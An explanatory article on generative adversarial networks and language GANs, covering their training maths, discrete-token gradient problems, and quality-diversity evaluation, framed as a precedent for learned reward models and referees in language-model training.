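# GAN discriminators and language GANs as a precedent for learned referees of language models

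## How generative adversarial training works

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images or sentences. The discriminator receives a mix of real examples and the generator's samples, and learns to score each one by how likely it is to be real. Training adjusts the generator's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to raise the scores its samples receive. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and tested it on small images of digits, faces and everyday objects.

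Generative adversarial training became very successful with images but not with text. Language GANs, which are text generators trained against a discriminator, performed worse than models trained by maximum likelihood, the simpler method that today's language models rely on. This history is relevant again because developers now train language models on the judgments of other models. A *learned referee* is any trained model whose judgment serves as the reward for another model, and a GAN discriminator was an early example. Some researchers who build such systems cite GANs as a warning. How far the warning applies depends on what a discriminator's score measures and why it has to keep changing.

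### Language models and maximum likelihood

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It treats text as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, given the tokens so far, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text:

q(x₁, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and repeats.

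Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the probability of real text, token by token. The model conditions on real preceding tokens during training but only on its own earlier tokens during generation, so small errors can compound (Lamb, 2021, *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models*). This mismatch is one reason to look for a training signal based on whole samples.

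Maximum likelihood has a second description, which makes it comparable with a GAN. Write p for the distribution of real text and q for the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

KL(p ‖ q) is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It equals the cross-entropy, −Σₓ p(x) log q(x), minus the entropy of the data. The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. Lowering the cross-entropy is the same as raising the likelihood of real text, so maximum likelihood minimises KL(p ‖ q). In practice a developer has a finite training set rather than p itself, and the equivalence then holds exactly for the distribution of that training set.

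The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose real text (p) is half questions and half statements, and a model (q) produces 99 per cent questions. With natural logarithms, KL(p ‖ q) is 1.61 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.64. As the model's share of statements approaches zero, KL(p ‖ q) grows without limit, while KL(q ‖ p) never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. If a model instead produces questions and statements equally often, but a tenth of its output is gibberish that never occurs in real text, KL(p ‖ q) is only 0.11 and KL(q ‖ p) is infinite.

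Maximum likelihood thus penalises a model heavily for missing parts of the data but only lightly for producing nonsense, and the reverse divergence does the opposite. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey of work on images, draw the same contrast: a model that minimises KL(p ‖ q) must cover all the data and may produce unrealistic samples as a result.

### The game between generator and discriminator

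A GAN aims at the same end, q equal to p, without ever computing the probability of a real example. The generator G takes random noise z as input and turns it into a sample G(z), and q is simply the distribution of the samples that come out. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The two networks play a minimax game:

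min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = Σₓ p(x) log D(x) + Σₓ q(x) log(1 − D(x))

(For images, the sums become integrals.) The first term is large when the discriminator gives real examples scores near 1, and the second is large when it gives generated samples scores near 0. The discriminator's task is ordinary classification with two labels. The generator can affect only the second term, through q, and is trained to reduce it.

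The two networks take turns training. Goodfellow and colleagues' procedure draws a small batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones, moves the discriminator's parameters one step up the slope of V, and repeats this k times. Then it draws fresh noise and moves the generator's parameters one step down the slope. They used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Fully training the discriminator before every generator step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would lead to overfitting. The hope is that the discriminator stays close to its best response as long as the generator changes slowly.

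The best response has a simple form. For any single x, the discriminator's choice of D(x) affects only p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D∗(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Most networks of this type compute an unbounded number first, the logit, and squash it into a probability at the end. The logit of D∗ is

log [D∗(x) / (1 − D∗(x))] = log [p(x) / q(x)]

An ideal discriminator therefore estimates a density ratio. Its logit is the logarithm of x's frequency in the real data divided by its frequency in the generator's output. The logit doesn't measure quality, so even a flawless sentence has a negative logit if the generator produces it more often than real writers do.

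With the ideal discriminator in place, the quantity that the generator minimises becomes

−log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, one takes the average m = (p + q)/2 and then the mean of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m). It is symmetric in p and q, and it is zero only when they coincide. The game therefore has a single solution. The generator reproduces the data distribution, D(x) equals 1/2 for every x, and the discriminator can do no better than toss a coin. The inability of a discriminator to tell generated output from the reference data, the real examples it compares that output with, goes by the name of parity.

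Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this solution, under the generous assumptions that both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the updates act directly on the distribution q. In practice, the updates act on a network's parameters, where the convexity that the proof needs is missing. Padala and Gujar add that the analysis doesn't estimate how much capacity is enough or guarantee convergence in a finite number of steps. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) conceded that no theory predicted whether the usual gradient training of a GAN should converge.

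Two losses for the generator are in common use. The original one is

minimise Σₓ q(x) log(1 − D(x))

and the "non-saturating" one, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended because the original gives almost no gradient when the discriminator rejects samples with confidence, is

minimise −Σₓ q(x) log D(x)

GAN images were sharp but often lacked variety, roughly as one would expect from a method that leans towards KL(q ‖ p). Goodfellow once believed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence explained the sharpness, but he changed his mind after researchers modified the generator's loss so that a GAN minimised KL(p ‖ q), the maximum-likelihood divergence. The samples were still sharp and still came from few of the kinds present in the data. He concluded that the lack of variety came from a defect in the training procedure. If he was right, changing the objective alone would not fix it.

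### A worked example with two outputs

Suppose only two outputs exist, A and B. Real data contain A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the generator produces A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The ideal discriminator gives A a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and B a score of 0.2. The logit is log 4 ≈ 1.39 for A, which is four times as common in the data as in the generator's output, and −1.39 for B, which is a quarter as common.

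Let the generator have a single parameter θ, with q(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ starts at −1.39. The slope of the original generator loss with respect to θ, holding the discriminator fixed, is

q(A) · q(B) · [log(1 − D(A)) − log(1 − D(B))] = 0.16 · (log 0.2 − log 0.8) = −0.22

A gradient step of size 1 raises θ by 0.22, which increases the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.24. (The non-saturating loss gives the same step here because the numbers are symmetric.) The discriminator then adapts to the new generator.

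| Output | Data | Generator before | Discriminator before | Logit before | Generator after | Discriminator after | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 | 0.24 | 0.77 | +1.21 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.76 | 0.21 | −1.34 |

Both logits have moved towards zero. With further rounds of small steps, the generator's probabilities approach 0.8 and 0.2, the discriminator's scores approach 1/2, and the generator's updates shrink towards zero.

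If the discriminator stops adapting and keeps its first scores, A continues to score higher than B however often it appears, so the generator moves past the correct mixture and ends up producing only A. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this sort of collapse when the generator trains too long against an outdated discriminator. Output that covers only a few of the kinds in the reference data is generally called mode collapse. The score has to change during training because it depends on a density ratio between the reference data and the current generator, and that ratio changes when the generator does.

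Goodfellow compared the generator's situation to "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", the branch of machine learning in which a system trains on rewards instead of target outputs. He noted that, unlike in the usual case, the generator receives the gradient of its reward as well as the reward, and the reward function changes in response to the generator's behaviour. He also thought that a discriminator resembled a teacher at least as much as an adversary, because the ratio it estimates is exactly the information the generator needs to improve.

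### Training a language model on scores

In reinforcement learning the model under training is the *policy*. The basic tool for language models is the policy gradient. A policy-gradient method samples outputs from the model, obtains a score r(x) for each, and moves the parameters along an estimate of

Σₓ q(x) · r(x) · ∇ log q(x)

where ∇ log q(x) is the direction in parameter space that makes x more probable. Outputs that scored well become more likely. The scorer can be anything that returns a number, since the method never needs to look inside it.

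Maximum likelihood training has the same form. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes supervised training and reinforcement learning as one formula with different settings. Supervised training uses text from a human-selected dataset and gives every example a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning uses text from the model itself and a scorer determines the weight.

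Goodfellow's tutorial shows that if the reward for x is p(x)/q(x), the exponential of the ideal discriminator's logit, then the policy gradient equals the maximum-likelihood gradient. In the example with two outputs, the reward is 4 for A and 0.25 for B. The generator produces A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, so weighting the samples by reward gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for A and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for B, which are their proportions in the real data. A perfect discriminator therefore provides all the information that maximum likelihood uses. An actual discriminator only approximates the ratio, and even with a perfect one, a few samples with very large rewards can dominate an update, which makes training noisy.

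Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, 64 in that paper's experiments, and scores them all. The *advantage* of answer i, the weight that its tokens receive in the update, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst one less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. The group mean serves as an estimate of the expected reward, for which earlier methods needed a second large network. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of this estimate depends on the group's size and how much its rewards vary.

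A reward model is trained, usually on preference pairs, to give a response a single score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the standard method, in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The most common way to train the reward model treats the probability that response a beats response b as a logistic function of r(a) − r(b), where r is the reward model's score. The reward model is therefore a classifier, like a discriminator, but it distinguishes preferred from rejected responses rather than real from generated samples. Lambert stresses that the resulting score is at best a proxy for what people want.

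A model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare responses, does the same job by generating text. Lambert's book treats "LLM-as-a-judge" as another name for generative reward modelling. In *SCOPE* (2026), for instance, a frozen copy of the original model reads a source document, writes a marking scheme for a task based on it, and grades the answers against that scheme.

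In self-play, a model improves by interacting with copies of itself or with counterparts that improve alongside it. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero made the method famous in board games, where the rules decide who has won. Recent versions for language models commonly use a Challenger that writes tasks and a Solver that answers them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows that several published systems fit this scheme and differ mainly in how they reward the two roles. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the simplest designs, in which a single model plays both roles under different prompts. The Solver's reward is the score of its answer, and the Challenger's is the negative of the Solver's average score, which pushes the Challenger towards harder tasks. In the full method, a frozen copy of the model also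 gives both roles a quality score from 0 to 7.

Language has no equivalent of the rules of chess, so open-ended self-play needs a referee as well as two players. In a GAN, the discriminator is both the opponent and the referee that provides the score. In Kuba and colleagues' design, the Challenger is the opponent, and the score comes from a reward model and the frozen copy, neither of which learns during the game.

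### The argument from precedent

Kuba and colleagues also cite two papers on GANs to explain why they did not train a separate Challenger, calling adversarial training "notoriously unstable". Their remark is about training an opponent, but other papers raise the same concern about training a referee. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reward against a language-model policy, reports mode collapse when the reward applies to every token, and proposes a remedy from the GAN literature. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator against a reward model, proves convergence for a particular optimiser with regularisation, and leaves stability at scale as an open question.

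Learned referees of language models resemble GAN discriminators and also descend from them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) traces this descent from GANs, through generative adversarial imitation learning, to current systems that train a discriminator alongside a language model. The imitation learning method, introduced in 2016, trains an agent to match an expert's behaviour by fooling a discriminator.

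Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Language GANs failed: adversarial training gave worse text generators than maximum likelihood did.
2. They failed because a learned scorer that moves during training is an unstable teacher.
3. The referees of language-model self-play are scorers of the same kind.
4. So developers should expect the same failures when such referees train language models.

The argument does not apply to self-play in which a program checks the answers. This excludes much of the existing work, since *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play so far concerns code and mathematics. Where a learned referee supplies the reward, the conclusion follows only if premise 2 correctly identifies why language GANs failed. If they failed for another reason, such as the difficulty of passing a gradient through discrete tokens, the conclusion would not follow even if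 premises 1 and 3 were true.

Premise 3 depends on the words "of the same kind". A GAN discriminator is learned, it keeps training alongside the generator, and it compares samples with reference data. The discriminator in *Right in the Right Way* has all three properties. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative variant is learned and keeps training, on the policy's new samples with 10% older data mixed in, but it scores answers without estimating how far they differ from a set of real examples. The referees in Kuba and colleagues' system are learned but fixed. A fixed referee cannot forget or cycle, but a player can still use the referee's errors to raise its score without any gain in quality, which is called referee exploitation.

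## How a discriminator trains a text generator

An image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score. For every pixel, calculus gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and the chain rule carries this information back to the generator's parameters θ:

∂D/∂θ = (∂D/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ)

The first factor is how the score changes with the sample x, and the second is how the sample changes with the parameters. Both exist for images, because a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the pixels.

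For text, the second factor is zero or doesn't exist. Suppose a generator has produced "The dog" and assigns the next word probabilities of 0.5 for "slept", 0.3 for "barked" and 0.2 for "sang". The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "slept" if it is below 0.5, "barked" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "sang" otherwise. A draw of 0.37 gives "slept", and it still gives "slept" after a training step raises that word's probability to 0.51. The small change in probability leaves the output the same, so the derivative is zero. In the rare case that the draw falls exactly on a boundary, the output jumps to another word and no derivative exists.

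The first factor, the discriminator's gradient, isn't much help either. A network represents each word by a vector (a list of numbers), and the gradient can show which way to move the vector for "slept" to raise the score. But there is probably no word a small step away in that direction, as *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pointed out.

The generator's expected score does change smoothly with its probabilities. If the discriminator gives the three sentences scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53, and a small shift in the probabilities changes it only slightly. One family of language GANs therefore used a policy gradient to train the generator on its expected score. Another family replaced the sampled word with a smooth blend of words.

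### SeqGAN: the score as a reward

Yu and colleagues used the policy gradient and were, to their knowledge, the first to extend GANs to sequences of discrete tokens. Their motive was exposure bias, the usual name for the mismatch between training and generation under maximum likelihood. Their generator was an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The discriminator was a convolutional network that took a finished sentence and returned the probability that it was real. Training ran as follows:

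1. Pretrain the generator on real text by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample sentences from the generator and pretrain the discriminator to tell them from real ones.
3. Sample a new sentence from the generator, word by word.
4. For each word in the sentence, estimate the score that the choice of this word leads to.
5. Update the generator with a policy gradient, using these estimates as weights.
6. After a set number of generator updates, sample fresh sentences, as many as there are real ones, and retrain the discriminator on both.
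7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the scores settle.

Step 4 is difficult because the discriminator can only score finished sentences. A promising opening may end badly, and its value depends on what comes next. Yu and colleagues borrowed a technique from programs that play Go, the Monte Carlo rollout. It keeps the first t words fixed, lets the generator complete the sentence N times, and averages the discriminator's scores for the N completions Y¹, …, Yᴺ. For a sentence of T words, the estimate for word t is

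Qₜ = (1/N) · Σₙ D(Yⁿ) if t < T, and Qₜ = D(Y) if t = T

and the generator's parameters move along

Σₜ Qₜ · ∇ log G(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the word at position t and G is its probability under the generator. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey, writes the same update as a loss: the negative log-likelihood of the generator's own sentence, with each word weighted by its expected score.

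The policy gradient uses only the value of the score, so SeqGAN gives up the slope that an image generator receives.

The balance between generator and discriminator training had a large effect on the result. In tests on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, Yu and colleagues found that with many generator updates for each discriminator update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator then lagged behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator after every round of generator training. Pairing the same real sentences with several different sets of generated ones also helped.

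### One score for twenty words

A single score gives the generator little information. This invented 20-word sentence, for example, has one obvious mistake, at word 13: "The council said on Monday that the new bridge will open to purple next spring after two years of work."

Suppose the discriminator gives this sentence a score of 0.10. Without rollouts, all 20 words receive the same weight, although 19 of them are fine. Rollouts give the words different weights. Most completions of the first 12 words are sensible, and their scores average, say, 0.40. After "purple", no completion can fix the sentence, and the average drops to about 0.12.

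| Words | Weight without rollouts | Weight with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 ("The" to "to") | 0.10 | about 0.40 |
| 13 ("purple") | 0.10 | about 0.12 |
| 14–19 ("next" to "of") | 0.10 | about 0.12 |
| 20 ("work") | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The rollouts locate the mistake, but the seven words after it also get low weights. These low weights do no harm on average, because any alternative to "next" at word 14 would also have scored about 0.12. The average of ∇ log G over the words the generator might choose is zero, so a weight common to all of them cancels out. This cancellation only happens over many samples, so the weights still add noise to each update.

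All the weights in the table are positive, so this particular update makes "purple" more probable. Its probability falls only over many samples, as better words in the same position gain more. The score of 0.10 doesn't indicate that "traffic" would have fitted, so the generator has to draw "traffic" by chance before it can benefit from the higher score. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about 10⁷⁴ possible sentences of 20 words, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them. An image generator, by contrast, can learn from a single sample which way to change every pixel.

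The rollouts also add noise. If the discriminator scores most completions close to 0 or close to 1, and the true average is 0.40, an average over 16 completions has a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large to distinguish a good word from a slightly better one. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 2,400 completions per word. Even with 16, the generator has to produce 3,040 extra words to evaluate one 20-word sentence. The discriminator also changes during training, so the same sentence can get a different score later. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) attributes much of the variance in the gradient to this change.

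### Blending words instead of choosing one

The alternative keeps the discriminator's slope and changes the sample. It builds on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of drawing a word in which all the randomness comes from outside the model. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) describes the procedure. The program draws a uniform random number uⱼ for every word j, converts it to gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), and picks the word with the largest log πⱼ + gⱼ, where πⱼ is the word's probability under the model. Each word j is then picked with probability exactly πⱼ.

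Picking the largest value is still an abrupt choice. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with weights that vary smoothly and sum to 1:

xⱼ = exp[(log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ] / Σₖ exp[(log πₖ + gₖ)/τ]

The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. In the earlier example, "slept", "barked" and "sang" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the random numbers are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the Gumbel-max trick picks "slept". Gumbel-softmax with τ = 1 returns a blend of 49 per cent "slept", 40 per cent "barked" and 11 per cent "sang", and with τ = 0.1 the blend is 89 per cent "slept" and 11 per cent "barked". The discriminator receives the corresponding blend of word vectors. Every step is now smooth, so the chain rule works as it does for images.

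The resulting gradient is biased because it improves the scores of blends, while the finished generator has to output whole words. Real text contains no blends, so the discriminator can also easily reject a generated sentence just for containing them, however good the sentence is.

A lower temperature reduces the mismatch, and *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) shows that the samples become single words as τ approaches zero. But then the original problem returns, because the output hardly responds to a small change. In the example, the slope of the weight x of "slept" with respect to the network's raw output for that word is x(1 − x)/τ. This is 0.25 at τ = 1 and 1.0 at τ = 0.1, but only about 0.0000001 at τ = 0.01, where the output is practically a single word.

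Developers of language GANs thus had to choose between a policy gradient, which is unbiased but noisy, and a relaxation such as Gumbel-softmax, which is less noisy but biased. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues described this trade-off in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019) and judged that methods with discrete samples had been more successful. RelGAN (2019), a prominent attempt with Gumbel-softmax, combined the relaxation with a more complex architecture based on relation networks.

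Feature mover GAN (FM-GAN) and cooperative training, both from 2018, also avoid reinforcement learning. Each trains the generator on an objective that is differentiable throughout, so neither needs a policy gradient. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers pursued such methods because reinforcement learning is often unstable, hard to optimise and sensitive to settings chosen before training.

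### Attempts to improve the reward

Most language GANs kept SeqGAN's policy gradient and tried to get more information from the discriminator. *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced MaliGAN, which dealt with scores that are all close to zero. This happens when the discriminator easily recognises everything the generator produces, which Che and colleagues found very common. If four sentences score 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, using the scores as weights produces almost no learning, even though the last sentence is clearly the best.

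MaliGAN converts each score D to D/(1 − D), an estimate of the density ratio p(x)/q(x). It then divides each ratio by the sum over the batch, which gives the four sentences shares of 0.11, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.45. Subtracting the average share of 0.25 leaves weights of about −0.14, −0.03, −0.03 and +0.20. The generator can therefore learn from any batch in which the scores differ, however low they are. GRPO's normalisation within a group of answers, introduced seven years later, has the same effect.

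Che and colleagues also shortened the stretch of text each score had to cover. They kept the first words of a real sentence, let the generator complete the rest several times, and compared only completions of the same opening. Their experiment used newspaper sentences of up to 35 words, with longer ones removed because the rollouts took too much computation. The real part started at 30 words and shrank in steps of five. They still concluded that the main obstacle for GANs on text was getting information from the discriminator to the generator. The discriminator could separate good samples from bad ones almost perfectly, but it was hard to work out which of the generator's choices were responsible.

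Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, thought that a verdict of real or fake was too crude for sentences. Their RankGAN replaces the discriminator with a ranker, which turns each sentence into a feature vector and measures its similarity α to a human-written reference sentence. The score of a generated sentence s depends on how it compares with a set of human-written sentences:

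score(s) = exp[γ · α(s)] / Σ exp[γ · α(s′)]

The sum covers s and the sentences in the comparison set, and γ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. Lin and colleagues average the score over several references. If the generated sentence has a similarity of 0.6, the only sentence in the comparison set is a human one with a similarity of 0.8, and γ is 5, the generated sentence scores 0.27. The ranker learns to score human sentences above generated ones, and the generator learns to reverse that order.

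When there is only one comparison sentence, RankGAN's formula is a logistic function of the difference between two similarities, much like the formula used to train reward models. Lin and colleagues hoped that relative scores would be less prone to vanishing gradients than yes-or-no classification. RankGAN still scores only finished sentences, so it needs rollouts, as SeqGAN does.

LeakGAN addresses the lack of feedback to the generator before the end of a sentence. In *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017) argued that a single score at the end carries too little information about sentence structure, especially in texts of more than 20 words. The discriminator computes this score from a vector of features in its last layer (1,720 features in their tests on artificial data), which are combined in a weighted sum and converted into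 a probability. In an ordinary GAN, the generator has no access to these features.

LeakGAN passes the discriminator's features of the unfinished sentence to the generator after every word. The generator's "Manager" network takes these features and outputs a goal, which is a direction in which they should move. Its "Worker" network combines the goal with the words so far to choose the next word. Training rewards the Worker when the features move in the directions of recent goals, and it adjusts the Manager's goals towards movements that led to high scores. The features give the generator some of the information that the policy gradient discards, because they show where the sentence lies in the space that the discriminator uses to judge it.

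Guo and colleagues also replaced raw scores with ranks, again to cope with scores near zero. In a batch of 64 sentences, their formula gives the best one a reward of 0.997 and the worst 0.002, whatever the discriminator's scores are. This keeps the size of the updates steady, but a batch of nearly perfect sentences gets the same rewards as a batch of poor ones.

*MaskGAN* (2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, changed the generator's task to filling in words deleted from a real sentence. In one example, the remaining text began "interactive telephone technology has taken a new leap in", and the generator continued with "its retail business". According to *Token Manipulation Generative Adversarial Network for Text Generation* (2020), the discriminator estimates the probability that each filled-in word is real, and the logarithm of this probability is the word's reward. A second network, the critic,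 estimates the expected total reward, which reduces the noise in the policy gradient.

Scoring every word makes rollouts unnecessary, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that this reduces the computation needed for training. But the discriminator's task is harder, because it has to judge each word in context, and a mistake may become clear only later in the sentence.

### Why nearly all of them started from maximum likelihood

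Almost every method in this family pretrained the generator by maximum likelihood before introducing the discriminator. When Yu and colleagues stopped pretraining after only 20 rounds, far from convergence, adversarial training was slow and unstable. The discriminator rejected the nearly random output with high confidence, so almost every word received the same low reward and the generator had no signal showing how to improve. Normalising the scores, as MaliGAN and LeakGAN do, can enlarge small differences in score between bad sentences, but it cannot supply good sentences that the generator never produces. Che and colleagues reported trouble getting stable, positive rewards even after careful pretraining.

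Relaxations did not remove the need for pretraining. According to de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, RelGAN did better than chance without pretraining but needed it to match models trained by maximum likelihood. Their own ScratchGAN was a rare exception that trained on whole words without pretraining.

Most language GANs of this period were therefore maximum-likelihood models with some adversarial fine-tuning. Their fluency cannot be credited to the discriminator alone, and experiments on them mainly test whether a discriminator can improve a generator that already produces passable text. Developers often kept the fine-tuning short or used small update steps. LeakGAN ran one round of maximum-likelihood training after every 15 adversarial rounds, partly to keep the generator from moving too far from the maximum-likelihood solution. These precautions limited both the damage from a bad reward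 and the improvement from a good one.

Pretraining makes the results from earlier language GANs more relevant to current systems, because both train a language model by maximum likelihood before a learned referee scores its output. Current models are stronger when that scoring begins. This makes useful rewards more likely, because more of the samples are worth reinforcing, but it doesn't remove the noise in the policy gradient. Wu and colleagues started from GPT-2, a pretrained language model from 2019, and found that the earlier adversarial methods did not work with large pretrained models until they also changed the discriminator and used a more stable policy-gradient algorithm.

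## How language GANs compared with maximum likelihood

The papers that introduced SeqGAN, RankGAN and LeakGAN reported that these models generated better text than models trained with maximum likelihood. But Li, Lan and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* that all three papers measured only the quality of the generated sentences, not their variety. When researchers began to measure both, most of the reported advantage disappeared.

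### Quality and diversity

Quality is how realistic the generated texts are, and diversity is how much they differ from one another. Li and colleagues define both mathematically, writing p for the distribution of real text and q for the model's. Quality is the average of some increasing function of p(x), such as log p(x), over the model's samples. Diversity depends only on q, and one measure of it is the entropy, −Σₓ q(x) log q(x), which is highest when the model produces every possible text equally often.

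The distribution of real text is unknown, so researchers usually estimated quality with BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. If mₙ is the share of generated n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts, then

BLEU-k = B · (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₖ)^(1/k)

where B is a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the references are "a cat sits on the mat" and "people wait on the bus", and a model generates "a cat sits on the bus". Every sequence of up to three words occurs in a reference, as do two of the three 4-grams and one of the two 5-grams. BLEU-5 is therefore (2/3 × 1/2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.80, although no reference describes a cat on a bus.

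In translation, BLEU compares the output with correct translations of the same sentence. The language GANs in these comparisons mostly generated text without a prompt, so researchers used the whole test set as the reference. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) point out in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* that BLEU then measures whether the output looks valid, but not how much of the real text the model can produce.

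*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a software platform for comparing text generators, introduced Self-BLEU to measure diversity. It is the average BLEU score of the generated sentences, each scored with the others as references, so a lower value means more variety. A model that outputs the same real test sentence 10,000 times would rank first on BLEU alone, with the best possible score of 1, but its Self-BLEU would also be 1, the worst possible.

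The artificial test that Yu and colleagues designed for SeqGAN has the same defect. In this test, an LSTM with random weights, the "oracle", plays the part of real text. It generates the training data, and because its probabilities are known, it can also score the trained model's output. The score is the oracle loss, −Σₓ q(x) log p(x), and lower is better. It is closely related to one of the KL divergences:

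KL(q ‖ p) = oracle loss − entropy of q

The oracle loss leaves out the model's entropy, which accounts for diversity. Suppose again that the only possible outputs are A and B, which occur in real data with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that reproduces these proportions exactly has an oracle loss of 0.50, while a model that only outputs A has a loss of 0.22 and appears better. Subtracting each model's entropy (0.50 and 0) gives divergences of 0 and 0.22, which correctly ranks the first model as better.

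### Temperature and the temperature sweep

A developer can improve BLEU or the oracle loss without any further training, by lowering the sampling temperature. A language model computes a raw number for every word in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. Dividing the raw numbers by a temperature α first has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/α and rescaling. If "slept", "barked" and "sang" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises "slept" to 0.66 and lowers "sang" to 0.11. At a temperature of 2, they move closer together, to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As α approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable word. (Unlike in Gumbel-softmax, the output is a whole word at any temperature.)

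Caccia and colleagues show the effect of temperature with a model trained on news sentences by maximum likelihood. At a temperature of 2, the grammar breaks down. At 1, the sentences are mostly grammatical but often make little sense as a whole. At 0.7, they are good and still varied. At 0, the model repeats a single sentence about a company's share price.

Temperature makes it hard to compare two models from one set of samples each. If one model has the better BLEU and the other has the better Self-BLEU, the first may behave like the second at a lower temperature. Caccia and colleagues therefore proposed a temperature sweep, in which they generate samples from each model at many temperatures, measure quality and diversity, and draw a curve for each model. If one model has higher quality than another at every level of diversity, it is better whatever balance of quality and diversity a user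 wants.

### Results of the sweep

Caccia and colleagues found that most official GAN code was prone to extreme mode collapse, which made the published results hard to reproduce. They built their own GAN on SeqGAN and added the most useful techniques from later models, such as LeakGAN's access to the discriminator's features and MaskGAN's rewards for individual words. They ran 300 trials to find the best combination of techniques and settings. The maximum-likelihood model used the same code with adversarial training switched off and got only one-sixth as many trials.

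On the artificial data, published oracle losses were 8.74 for SeqGAN, 8.25 for RankGAN and 7.04 for LeakGAN, all better than the 9.40 for maximum likelihood at a temperature of 1. But at a temperature of 0.4, the maximum-likelihood model had a loss of 5.50, lower than any of the GANs, and at 0.001 it reached 4.58 by producing practically the same sequence every time.

To measure diversity as well as quality, Caccia and colleagues combined the oracle loss with the test loss, the cross-entropy −Σₓ p(x) log q(x) on held-out data. Maximum likelihood then beat SeqGAN, LeakGAN and their own GAN over the whole range of trade-offs between quality and diversity. Cooperative training, a method without reinforcement learning, matched maximum likelihood but required a much more complicated algorithm.

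They also tested the models on EMNLP News, a standard collection of news sentences. For the established GANs, they used results from *Neural Text Generation*, a survey co-written by developers of SeqGAN and LeakGAN.

| Source of text | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
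| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

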